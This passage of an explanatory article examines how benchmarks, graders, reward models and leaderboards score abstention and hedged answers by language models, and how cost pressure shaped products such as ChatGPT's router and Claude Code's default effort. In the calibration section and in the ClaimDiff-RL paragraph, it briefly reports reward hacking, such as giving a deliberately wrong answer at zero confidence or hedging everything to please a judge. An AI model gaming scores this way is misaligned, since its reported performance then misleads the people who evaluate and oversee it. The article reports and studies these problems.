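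The models in that study date from 2025, but a newer one had a similar result. BullshitBench tests models with questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of them, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power, objected to about 35%.

### Answering twice

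Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of verification on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently, then received each question with both of its answers and judged whether they were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and "I don't know" if they weren't.

The baseline is the average result of the same two answers without the check. GPT-4.1 graded everything. The four models ran on their default settings in February 2026, with no attempt to equalise cost, so the experiment compares each model with itself and provides little evidence about which model is best.

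Kalai and colleagues ran the test on the plain questions and again with an open rubric. When the rubric gave no credit for abstaining, they changed the last step, and the model picked the better of its two answers. These are the scores per 100 questions:

| Model | Method | Plain question, *L* = 0 | Plain question, *L* = 1 | Stated rubric, *L* = 0 | Stated rubric, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
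| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 71 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two answers and check | 61 | 52 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 49 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | Two answers and check | 42 | 28 | 51 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | One answer | 49 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | Two answers and check | 36 | 21 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 37 | 7 | 46 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two answers and check | 34 | 14 | 47 | 17 |

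The check lowers every model's accuracy on plain questions by 3 to 13 points. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same replies score 7 to 23 points above the baseline. With a stated rubric, the check helps at both penalties, although picking the better of two answers adds only a point or two of accuracy.

The table also shows that models can improve without any checking. Stating a one-point penalty raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22, and the two-answer check then added only 4 more points. The statement alone also helped GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at least as much as the check did afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the check (9 points) than from the statement (3 points). The statement costs almost nothing because it adds only a little text to the question. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering too often.

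### When does the check pay for itself?

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the plain-question score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right and scored 43, so it answered 28% of questions wrong. With the check, it got 61% right and scored 52, so it answered 9% wrong.

Suppose a right answer is worth *v* to the user, a wrong one does harm worth *e*, and an abstention is worth nothing. If the check adds a cost of *k* per question, the average value of asking Gemini 3 Pro a question, before the cost of the first answer, is

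0.71*v* − 0.28*e* without the check, and

0.61*v* − 0.09*e* − *k* with it.

The check is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds the right answers it throws away plus its cost:

0.19*e* > 0.10*v* + *k*.

Abstentions may also do harm, for example because the user then has to look up the answer. Gemini 3 Pro abstained on 29 more questions per hundred, so a harm of *a* per abstention adds 0.29*a* to the right-hand side.

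The experiment cost $2,778.56, which gives a rough idea of *k*. Four models each handled five versions of 4,326 questions, with three calls for each version, so there were about 260,000 calls at roughly a cent each. The check needs two extra calls, one for the second answer and one for the judgement, so *k* was about 2 cents on average. It would have differed between models, and judging may well cost less than answering. The last column below uses 2 cents for all four models and assumes that a right answer is worth $1.

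| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | $0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | $0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | $0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | $0.50 |

The percentages come from rounded scores and could be off by about a point, which matters most for Claude Opus 4.5, where the changes are smallest. But in every case the check is worthwhile even if a mistake does somewhat less harm than a right answer does good. For most people who want a fact for a serious purpose, a mistake presumably does at least that much harm.

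Checking is harder to justify for questions that hardly matter. If a right answer is worth 1 cent, Gemini 3 Pro's check pays for itself only when an error costs more than about 11 cents, and nearly all of that threshold comes from the price of the extra calls. A company offering a free chatbot for idle questions could reasonably decide to skip the check.

The two-answer check is also fairly crude. Ten of Gemini 3 Pro's 29 extra abstentions per hundred questions replaced correct answers. The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes twice, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.5 still got 20% of the questions wrong. Looking up the answer might reduce both problems, at a different cost.

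### What an accuracy–cost chart shows

On a chart of accuracy against cost, Gemini 3 Pro gets 71% for the price of one call without the check and 61% for the price of three with it. The chart doesn't show that errors fall from 28% to 9% with the check. The unchecked version looks both better and cheaper, so the Pareto line, which connects the best available trade-offs, would leave out the checked version. The same is true of the other three models.

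How far checking lowers a model's place on a speed chart depends on how the developer runs the check. If the model generates both answers at once, the user waits for the slower one and then for the judgement. That is less than three times the usual wait, but the user can't see any of the answer until the judgement is finished.

Commentators use charts of this kind to recommend models. Artificial Analysis plots its Intelligence Index against cost per task, with a Pareto line and a green box labelled "Most attractive quadrant". The blogger Simon Willison wrote that DeepSeek V4 Flash was "looking very good" on it, with a score of 50 for about 3 cents a task. The cost axis is logarithmic and runs from 2 cents to $3, so tripling a model's cost moves it more than a fifth of the way across the chart, away from the green box.

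That chart gives some credit for abstaining, because 5% of the Index depends on the hallucination rate. By Artificial Analysis' definition, the two-answer check cuts Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate on SimpleQA from about 97% (28 out of 29) to 23% (9 out of 39). If the check had the same effect on AA-Omniscience, the model would lose 1 Index point for accuracy and gain nearly 4 for its lower hallucination rate. It would also lose points on the other tests wherever the check withheld a right answer, so its overall score could rise or fall. A chart based on accuracy alone would give it no credit for the lower hallucination rate.

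### Is the extra thinking wasted?

Cost per task is still worth publishing. Customers pay for every token, including reasoning that produces nothing useful, and *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning than right ones. If rankings ignored cost, a developer could raise a model's score slightly by making it reason for ten times as long, and customers would pay for the extra tokens. The gap between $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5 is useful to anyone who doesn't need the last three points.

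Accuracy may not capture what the extra reasoning achieves. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) studied two open models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. They controlled how long each model reasoned, from 500 to 8,000 tokens, by cutting it off at the limit or inserting "Wait" if it was about to stop early. The model then answered only if the probability it assigned to its answer was above a threshold of 0, 50 or 95%.

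With the confidence threshold at 0, both models answered every problem and improved at similar rates as they reasoned for longer. With the threshold at 95%, they answered few or no problems on a small reasoning budget, and more as the budget grew. Longer reasoning made R1-32B more confident in its right answers, including ones it had already found, so more of them passed the threshold. The accuracy of the answers it gave sometimes fell as the budget rose, mainly because it attempted more problems.

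Jurayj and colleagues scored the results under three sets of odds. "Exam" odds have no penalty, "Jeopardy" odds deduct 1 point for a mistake, and "High-Stakes" odds deduct 20, so answering raises the expected score only above about 95% confidence. At Jeopardy odds, abstaining below 95% confidence greatly improved both models' scores. R1-32B scored well above s1-32B at larger budgets, although the two had looked about equally good on accuracy alone. Extra reasoning had made R1-32B better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which accuracy doesn't measure.

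The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points, and the result needs repeating on a larger test. It may also be specific to mathematics. A model can use reasoning to solve a competition problem and check whether the steps fit together, but not to find a stranger's birthday, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning produced unjustified confidence instead.

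Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that they also left the cost of computing out of their scores. A follow-up, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), counts that cost but not the risk of a wrong answer. It measures how the benefit of additional reasoning changes as the budget grows. Someone choosing a model for real work would need to count both the cost and the risk.

### Stopping before the full answer

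If a model could predict early on that it would fail, it could abstain then and save the cost of continuing, including any expensive check.

Davidov and colleagues, of Oxford University and Amazon, built a system that can stop and abstain at any token. As the model writes, a small network uses its internal state to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right. Abstaining earns a fixed partial credit, as in the scheme that gives 0.75 points for "I don't know", and the system stops as soon as the estimated probability falls below that credit. They prove that if the estimates were perfect, this would never score worse on average than always finishing the answer. It can still score worse than a rule that waits longer before stopping if the probability often rises again after falling below the credit.

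The estimates are imperfect, but they helped. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 normally gets 16% right. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. Another small model, Qwen2.5, improved from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

A model saves the most tokens when it decides whether to abstain after reading only the question, before writing anything. Stopping partway through an attempt saved 92–95% as many tokens as this method at a 90% abstention rate, and 63–86% as many at a 10% rate, but it led to better decisions about which attempts to abandon.

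If Phi-3 answers one problem in ten and gets 64% of those right, its accuracy across all problems is about 6%, down from 16%, so accuracy-only scoring would make abstaining look terrible. A 90% abstention rate is too high for most uses, but accuracy also falls at lower rates whenever the system stops an attempt that would have succeeded.

### Chains of cheap and expensive models

Companies can also save money by sending each question to a cheap model first and passing it to an expensive one only if the cheap model isn't confident. Researchers call this a cascade. Normally, only the last model in a cascade can abstain. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the cheap model abstain as well. It answers if its confidence is high and passes the question on if its confidence is middling. If its confidence is very low, the whole cascade abstains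 and the question never reaches the expensive model.

This works because small and large models tend to struggle with the same questions. Zellinger and colleagues give an example in which the expensive model would abstain on 30% of questions. Suppose the cheap model can identify a fifth of those, or 6% of all questions, and is right four times out of five when it predicts an abstention. It then also abstains unnecessarily on 1.5% of questions. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much to run, the total bill becomes

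0.925 + 0.075 × 0.1 = 0.9325

of what it was, a saving of 6.75%. The abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

They then tested 16 two-model chains, built from Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen models, on six benchmarks. To compare chains with and without early abstention, they used a combined loss:

loss = share wrong + λ₁ × cost + λ₂ × share abstained.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ represent how much a user minds cost and abstention compared with errors. Zellinger and colleagues chose the best confidence thresholds for each of many pairs of values, then averaged the results. On average, early abstention cut cost by 13.0%, errors by 5.0% and the combined loss by 2.2%, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1 percentage points.

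Results varied widely around these averages. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters screened questions for one with 405 billion, the cost fell by 21% and errors by 11%, but the chain abstained on 11 more questions in every hundred. For a pair of Qwen models closer in size, the cost barely changed. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, early abstention made the combined loss 2.0% worse. The method helped most when users cared about cost and didn't much mind abstentions.

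A newer paper, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), combines the chain with stopping partway. Its system monitors the cheap model's confidence as the model writes, and can hand the question to a stronger model mid-answer if the answer is going badly. The rule for when to do so accounts for both computing costs and the consequences of errors.

With early abstention, a model can abstain more and cost less, so cost rankings don't penalise all abstention. But its benefit in the Zellinger experiments was mostly financial. The average error rate fell from 13.7% to 13.0%, a relative cut of 5%. The chains abstained on about four more questions in every hundred, so most of those extra abstentions must have replaced right answers and lowered accuracy by about three points.

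On an accuracy–cost chart, early abstention would look like a reasonable trade of slightly lower accuracy for a lower price. Gemini 3 Pro's two-answer check would look like a mistake on the same chart because it lowered accuracy and raised the price, even though it removed two-thirds of the model's errors.

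## What happens to hedged answers when they are scored?

The abstention methods described so far give the user either a plain answer or none. A model can also hedge, as in "I think it was 1912, but I am not sure". On most factual tests, the hedge does not change the score.

### How a SimpleQA grader handles doubt

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe SimpleQA's grader in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It is a ChatGPT model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions amount to two questions:

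1. Does anything in the reply contradict the reference answer? If so, the reply is incorrect, however much doubt it expresses.
2. If not, does the reply contain the whole reference answer? If it does, the reply is correct. If it doesn't, the grade is "not attempted".

A hedged answer can get the same grade as an unhedged one. Suppose someone asks what year the Titanic sank, and the model replies "I think it was 1912, but I am not sure". The reply gets full marks, as "1912" alone would, because it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. If the question were what year the ship left the slipway, the reference answer would be 1911, and both replies would be incorrect.

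Google researchers later cleaned up the test and revised the grader, as Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) explain in *SimpleQA Verified*. They had the original grader mark the same replies ten times and looked at where its verdicts varied most. Hedged replies were one of the recurring problems. Under the new rules, a reply that lists several candidates counts as an attempt only if it settles on one as the most likely. This table applies both sets of rules to the sinking of the Titanic:

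| Reply | Original grader | Revised grader |
|---|---|---|
| "I think it was 1912, but I am not sure" | Correct | Correct |
| "I think it was 1911, but I am not sure" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "Either 1911 or 1912" | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "Either 1911 or 1912, more likely 1912" | Unclear | Correct |
| "Some time before the First World War" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

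The revised rule stops a model from earning points by listing guesses until one is right. But a model still gets no credit for indicating how likely its answer is to be right. It can avoid an "incorrect" grade by being vague, but if it names the wrong year, admitting doubt doesn't change the grade. The "Hedged" figure that Haas and colleagues report, which is 64.5% for Claude Opus 4, is only the share of replies that the grader marked "not attempted".

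Other tests use similar rules. *SealQA* (2025), a test for models with web search, reuses the SimpleQA template. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs its grader to ignore "linguistic cues" in the answer. That makes sense for calibration researchers, who need to know whether an answer is right before they compare it with the confidence expressed. An accuracy leaderboard does not make that comparison. OpenAI staff have complained that AA-Omniscience also ignores hedging.

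SimpleQA Verified gives some credit for abstaining, because it ranks models by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of the full set right. Its F1 of 28.3 put it level with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which attempted nearly every question and got 27.8% right. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on new models, also uses F1 and describes abstention as "neither free nor fatal" under that measure.

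F1 creates an odd incentive, however. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *n* abstentions,

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

Answering one more question instead of abstaining adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. Answering therefore raises F1 whenever *p* is above half the model's current F1, so lower-scoring models have more incentive to guess. The threshold is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led with 55.6, and about 12% for o4-mini, which scored 23.4.

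### Do raters and judges mark down doubt?

Many tests and training methods have no reference answer, so a person, a reward model or another language model judges the answers. To test whether these judges give lower scores to answers that express doubt, researchers add a hedge to an answer and leave the rest unchanged.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models score hedged answers to questions of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Each answer came in two forms, one starting "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. All five scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy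 at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias fairly easily by removing the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. After the change, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. But Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the bias would remain in a finished product. *BiasReducer* (2026), another correction method, lists confidence among the attributes it can target, alongside length and sycophancy.

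AI judges can have the same bias even with the reference answer in front of them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had already marked. These are the shares of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
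| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

These judges are old now, and they varied a lot in how they treated hedges. GPT-4-turbo even accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. Giving the judge a reference answer seems to reduce the effect of hedging. Hedges barely changed Llama-3-70B's judgments when it had a reference answer, but they changed them a lot when it had to choose between two replies without one. In that comparison, it preferred the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to that model's replies.

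Nine people also marked a sample of 100 answers, three people for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. But they compared each reply with a reference answer, so this is weak evidence of how people rate a reply when they don't know the correct answer.

If models hedge more often when they are wrong, "I'm not sure" is evidence against the answer, so a judge that can't check the facts may have good reason to score hedged answers lower. That might explain some of the bias in reward models, which have no reference answer, but it doesn't justify the same bias in GPT-4o.

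Some developers also penalise hedging deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each uncertain phrase beyond a free allowance, so five excess phrases reduce the reward to about 61% of what it would have been. The penalty is meant to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging everything.

### What voting leaderboards reward

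Arena's voters usually have no reference answer either. The most direct data on how they treat abstention comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which classified the replies in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons. Its closest category to abstention is replies that decline a task for lack of ability, context or information.

| Type of reply | Share of all votes won | Share won against normal replies |
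|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Declines for lack of ability, context or information | 16% | 13% |
| Declines on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Normal replies win only 36% of the time, presumably because many votes are ties. At these rates, a model that abstained on one prompt in ten and otherwise performed like a typical model would win 34% of its votes instead of 36%.

Even that small loss probably overstates how much a model loses by abstaining at the right time. Pasch compares abstentions with normal replies of every quality, whereas a model that abstains well mostly gives up wrong answers, some of which would have lost anyway. Pasch's category also includes replies from models that couldn't get live data, which is a different problem from not knowing a fact. In the human preference data studied in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), whether a reply declined the request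 did little to distinguish the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

Arena tries to correct for presentation with what it calls style control. This adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = log *s*(A) − log *s*(B) + *γ* × (style of A − style of B).

When Arena introduced style control in 2024, it measured style by a reply's length and its number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Arena estimates the style coefficients *γ* from the votes, so a model no longer gains from voters' general liking for long, formatted replies. Hedging wasn't among the style measures. "Probably 1847, but I'm not certain" is only a few words longer than "1847", so if voters dislike the doubt, nearly all of the resulting loss stays in the model's rating. Style control may help a model that abstains, because the formula would attribute some of its losses to "I don't know" being short and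 unformatted, but it wouldn't make up for the missing answer.

Arena could add hedging to the style features it adjusts for, but the adjustment would treat a justified doubt and an empty caveat alike. Corrections can also go too far. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long replies, now tend to penalise length and sometimes rank a concise wrong answer above a long right one. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes how a rival voting leaderboard pairs models based on how uncertain the comparison still is, so that popular models don't take up most of the votes. This makes the ratings more precise but doesn't change what voters like.

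Votes also can't show whether users leave when a model declines to answer. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured this by using the randomness in models' replies. The same model sometimes declines a request and sometimes complies with a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared what users did next. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write back after the model declined. The other six showed no clear effect. The prompts were risky, so these were mostly safety refusals, but Kireyev says the method would also work for hedging. Labelling costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, and a chatbot company could use logs it already has.

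### Scores that give credit for doubt

The Brier score, devised for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (*q* − *c*)².

To score a hedge expressed in words, someone first has to turn the words into a number. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reproduces figures for how people read such words, including 95% for "almost certain", 80% for "likely" and 50% for "uncertain".

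Suppose a model says that Mary Anning died in 1847, and its answers to questions like this are right 60% of the time. The table shows its Brier score at different levels of stated confidence. The last three columns show the Decision Score, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026. A higher Decision Score is better.

| Stated confidence | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Average Brier | Decision Score if right | Decision Score if wrong | Average Decision Score |
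|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 95% ("almost certain") | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.36 | 99.9 | 4.9 | 61.9 |
| 80% ("likely") | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 98 | 18 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 92 | 32 | 68 |
| 50% ("uncertain") | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 67.5 |

On both measures, the model does best by stating 60%, its true chance of being right. If *q* is the confidence it states and *p* is its true chance, the average Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the score is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

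But under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They show that it can arise on practical datasets if the reward allows it, and they construct rewards that resist it.

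The Decision Score avoids the loophole by adding accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the score for each question as

50 × (1 + *c* − (*q* − *c*)²).

Higher stated confidence raises the score of a right answer from 50 towards 100 and lowers the score of a wrong one from 50 towards 0. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 50. A model that gives its best answer and states its true chance of being right, *p*, averages 50 × (1 + *p*²), which is above 50 unless *p* is zero.

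Artificial Analysis describes the score as the payoff from acting on an answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold and sending the question elsewhere when it isn't, averaged over every threshold. This is closely related to the partial-credit scheme that Kalai and colleagues use, where abstaining earns *t* points. Averaged over all values of *t* from 0 to 1, a model that answers only when its confidence *q* is above *t* earns

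*cq* + (1 − *q*²)/2,

which is exactly the Decision Score divided by 100. So the leaderboard doesn't have to choose a single penalty for everybody, which was one of the objections to penalising wrong answers.

The new Decision Score has already changed some comparisons. On a document-reading test, a model called Clef got 36% of documents right and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24%. Both have a Decision Score of 54.5 because Celeris-1.1 Decision had a better Brier score, 0.15 compared with Clef's 0.27 (lower is better).

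All of these figures come from the company's Decision Index, which is mainly for decision models. These models choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each, so nobody has to interpret a word like "probably". The Decision Score makes up 85% of the Index. The rest tests whether a model answers consistently when a question is reworded. Models from Baseten lead that test because they often choose "I don't know" and stick to it, which shows that a score can also reward doubt too easily.

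A chatbot leaderboard could also require a numerical confidence with each answer. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage when answering SimpleQA questions. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their chances of being right. A Brier score would have penalised this overconfidence, while SimpleQA's main scores don't take it into account.

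### Does doubt help the user?

A hedge is useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. If it hedges 40 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones, a user who checks only those 40 will catch 30 mistakes. If it adds "I may be wrong" to all 100, a user with time for 40 checks has to choose at random and will catch about 16.

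The case against hedging is that models don't hedge selectively enough. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) concludes that the words models use to express confidence don't reliably indicate whether they are right. Fein and colleagues argue for removing the bias against hedges, but if a model's hedges are close to random, a reward model that doesn't penalize them mostly trains the model to add more words. Those results cover models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may hedge more selectively.

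The case for hedging is that people trust confident answers too much, a problem that *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studies in several languages. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. It also cites evidence that phrases like "I'm not sure, but…" make people less confident in a model and less likely to rely on it. This helps users when the answer is wrong but hurts them when it is right, so it is important that models hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong.

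Users may dislike caution even when it is justified. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 replies each. Some replies were correct and some were made up, and most participants also saw some that said only "I'm unable to answer that question". Participants were most satisfied with the correct replies, but they preferred the made-up replies to the abstentions, even though they rated the made-up replies as less accurate than the correct ones. They rated the answers of a model that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of a model that always answered. Explaining the reason for an abstention, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction when abstentions were rare but not when they were frequent.

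The experiment tested abstentions rather than hedges. Its questions came from an existing benchmark, so the participants had little at stake. Someone choosing a medicine would presumably mind a made-up answer much more. But people who vote on Arena or rate replies for training often have little at stake too, so they may well share the participants' preferences.

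## Has competition on price and speed reduced checking in deployed products?

A company that runs a model pays for every token the model uses to check its answers, and users wait while it checks. Hosting companies provide the most direct evidence of whether this cost and delay lead to worse answers, because many of them sell access to the same open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that training produces. If two hosts' copies of a model perform differently, the cause must be how the hosts run them.

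### The same model from different hosts

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August to measure how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. It runs a reference copy of the model with the developer's official weights and recommended settings, then gives that copy and every endpoint the same three tests. The tests consist of 500 software tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 25 questions that each require reading about 100,000 tokens of documents. An endpoint's score is the average of its three results, each as a percentage of the reference copy's result.

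Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 endpoints for six models, tested in October and early November. It classed 24 of them as below the reference score of 100 because their whole 95% confidence interval was under 100. If every endpoint were as good as the reference, two or three would meet that criterion by chance, so most of the 24 shortfalls must be real. The intervals average about 4 points either way, so the test would miss many smaller losses.

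The biggest losses came from limits on the length of a reply. A model may need tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning to answer an HLE question, and if the host cuts it off first, the model never gives an answer. These are some of the HLE results for two models from the Chinese company Z.ai:

| Model | What happened on the endpoint | HLE score | Reference copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Replies capped at 16,384 tokens | 7.6% | 63.6% |
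| GLM-5.3 | Replies capped at 32,000 tokens | 24.8% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Reasoning often went round in loops until it hit the limit | 19.6% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Replies capped at about 32,000 tokens (two endpoints) | 22.3% and 28.5% | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | About 30% less reasoning, with no cut-off (two endpoints) | 48.4% and 48.6% | 55.4% |

An endpoint that scored 7.6% on HLE but matched the reference on the other two tests would still score about 71 on the Index. Its HLE score would be 12% of the reference's 63.6%, and the average of 12, 100 and 100 is about 71.

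Hosts also compress the weights (quantization), for example by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 8, so the chips have less data to move for every token. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · B300 · Precision comparison* puts the cost of running an earlier GLM model at $0.61 per million tokens with 4-bit weights and $1.48 with 8-bit weights. Compression rounds off every weight, and the rounding errors can add up to a wrong answer, but Artificial Analysis found little sign of this. All three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights were statistically in line with the 8-bit reference, scoring from 97.2 to 104.2.

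Some of the other losses look like the result of bugs. Two endpoints for Meta's Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs as numbers when the software tool expected text, and scored about 50% on the tool test, compared with 59% for the reference. This error saves the host no money. Artificial Analysis says that hosts trade accuracy for speed and cost and that they sometimes ship bugs, but it doesn't say how many of the 24 shortfalls come from each cause.

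All three tests measure accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. The tool test includes some tasks where the model should recognise that no tool is needed, but none of the three gives credit for abstaining. A reply cut off before the answer therefore scores the same as a wrong answer. The wrong answer is usually worse for a user, because a missing answer is obvious. The 7-point loss may therefore understate the problem with the two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints that reasoned less, since their replies looked complete even though the model may have checked them less.

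### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons before it answers. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their questions then went to the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they chose "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that it made the change "To maximize choice".

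Press reports gave other reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer a hard question. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a way to save money. All three reasons could be true, but the claim about daily users comes from one anonymous source and includes no figure.

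Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, who kept the router, he said the share had risen from 7% to 24%. If free users went back to their old habits in December, about 6% of them stopped getting answers from reasoning models. The Decoder says hundreds of millions of people lost the router, so tens of millions could have been affected in this way. None of these sources measured how many more wrong answers those users received.

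In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the two lower settings for thinking time in GPT-5.2 Thinking because "we observed users prefer faster responses", and it made another small cut to the standard setting in February. The January update also accidentally shortened the Extended setting, which OpenAI reversed about three weeks later. In March, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer unnecessary caveats, in response to user feedback, and said such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks".

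Less reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more mistakes over time, because the fast models have also improved. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant was more accurate than its predecessor, and it said the same of GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default in May (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). Someone using the default may well get better answers than a year earlier, but worse ones than OpenAI's models would give with more time.

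Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it continues to think or use tools, and to add what it finds later. This shortens the wait without cutting the thinking or tool use, but a user who reads the first lines and leaves will miss anything that a later check finds.

### Claude Code's default effort

Anthropic has explained a similar decision much more fully. In February 2026, Claude Code, its tool for programmers, ran Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort by default. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and that the extra tokens used up customers' allowances. Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March, after internal tests showed that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It gives no figures for these results.

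Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector so that people could switch back, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, it restored high effort, calling the change "the wrong tradeoff". It later set the default for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 one level higher.

Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to a possible shortage of computing power at Anthropic. In its own account, Anthropic doesn't mention a shortage and says it never intentionally degrades its models. But it does say medium effort helped customers stay within their usage limits. Companies set such limits because computing is expensive, so cost played some part even if there was no shortage.

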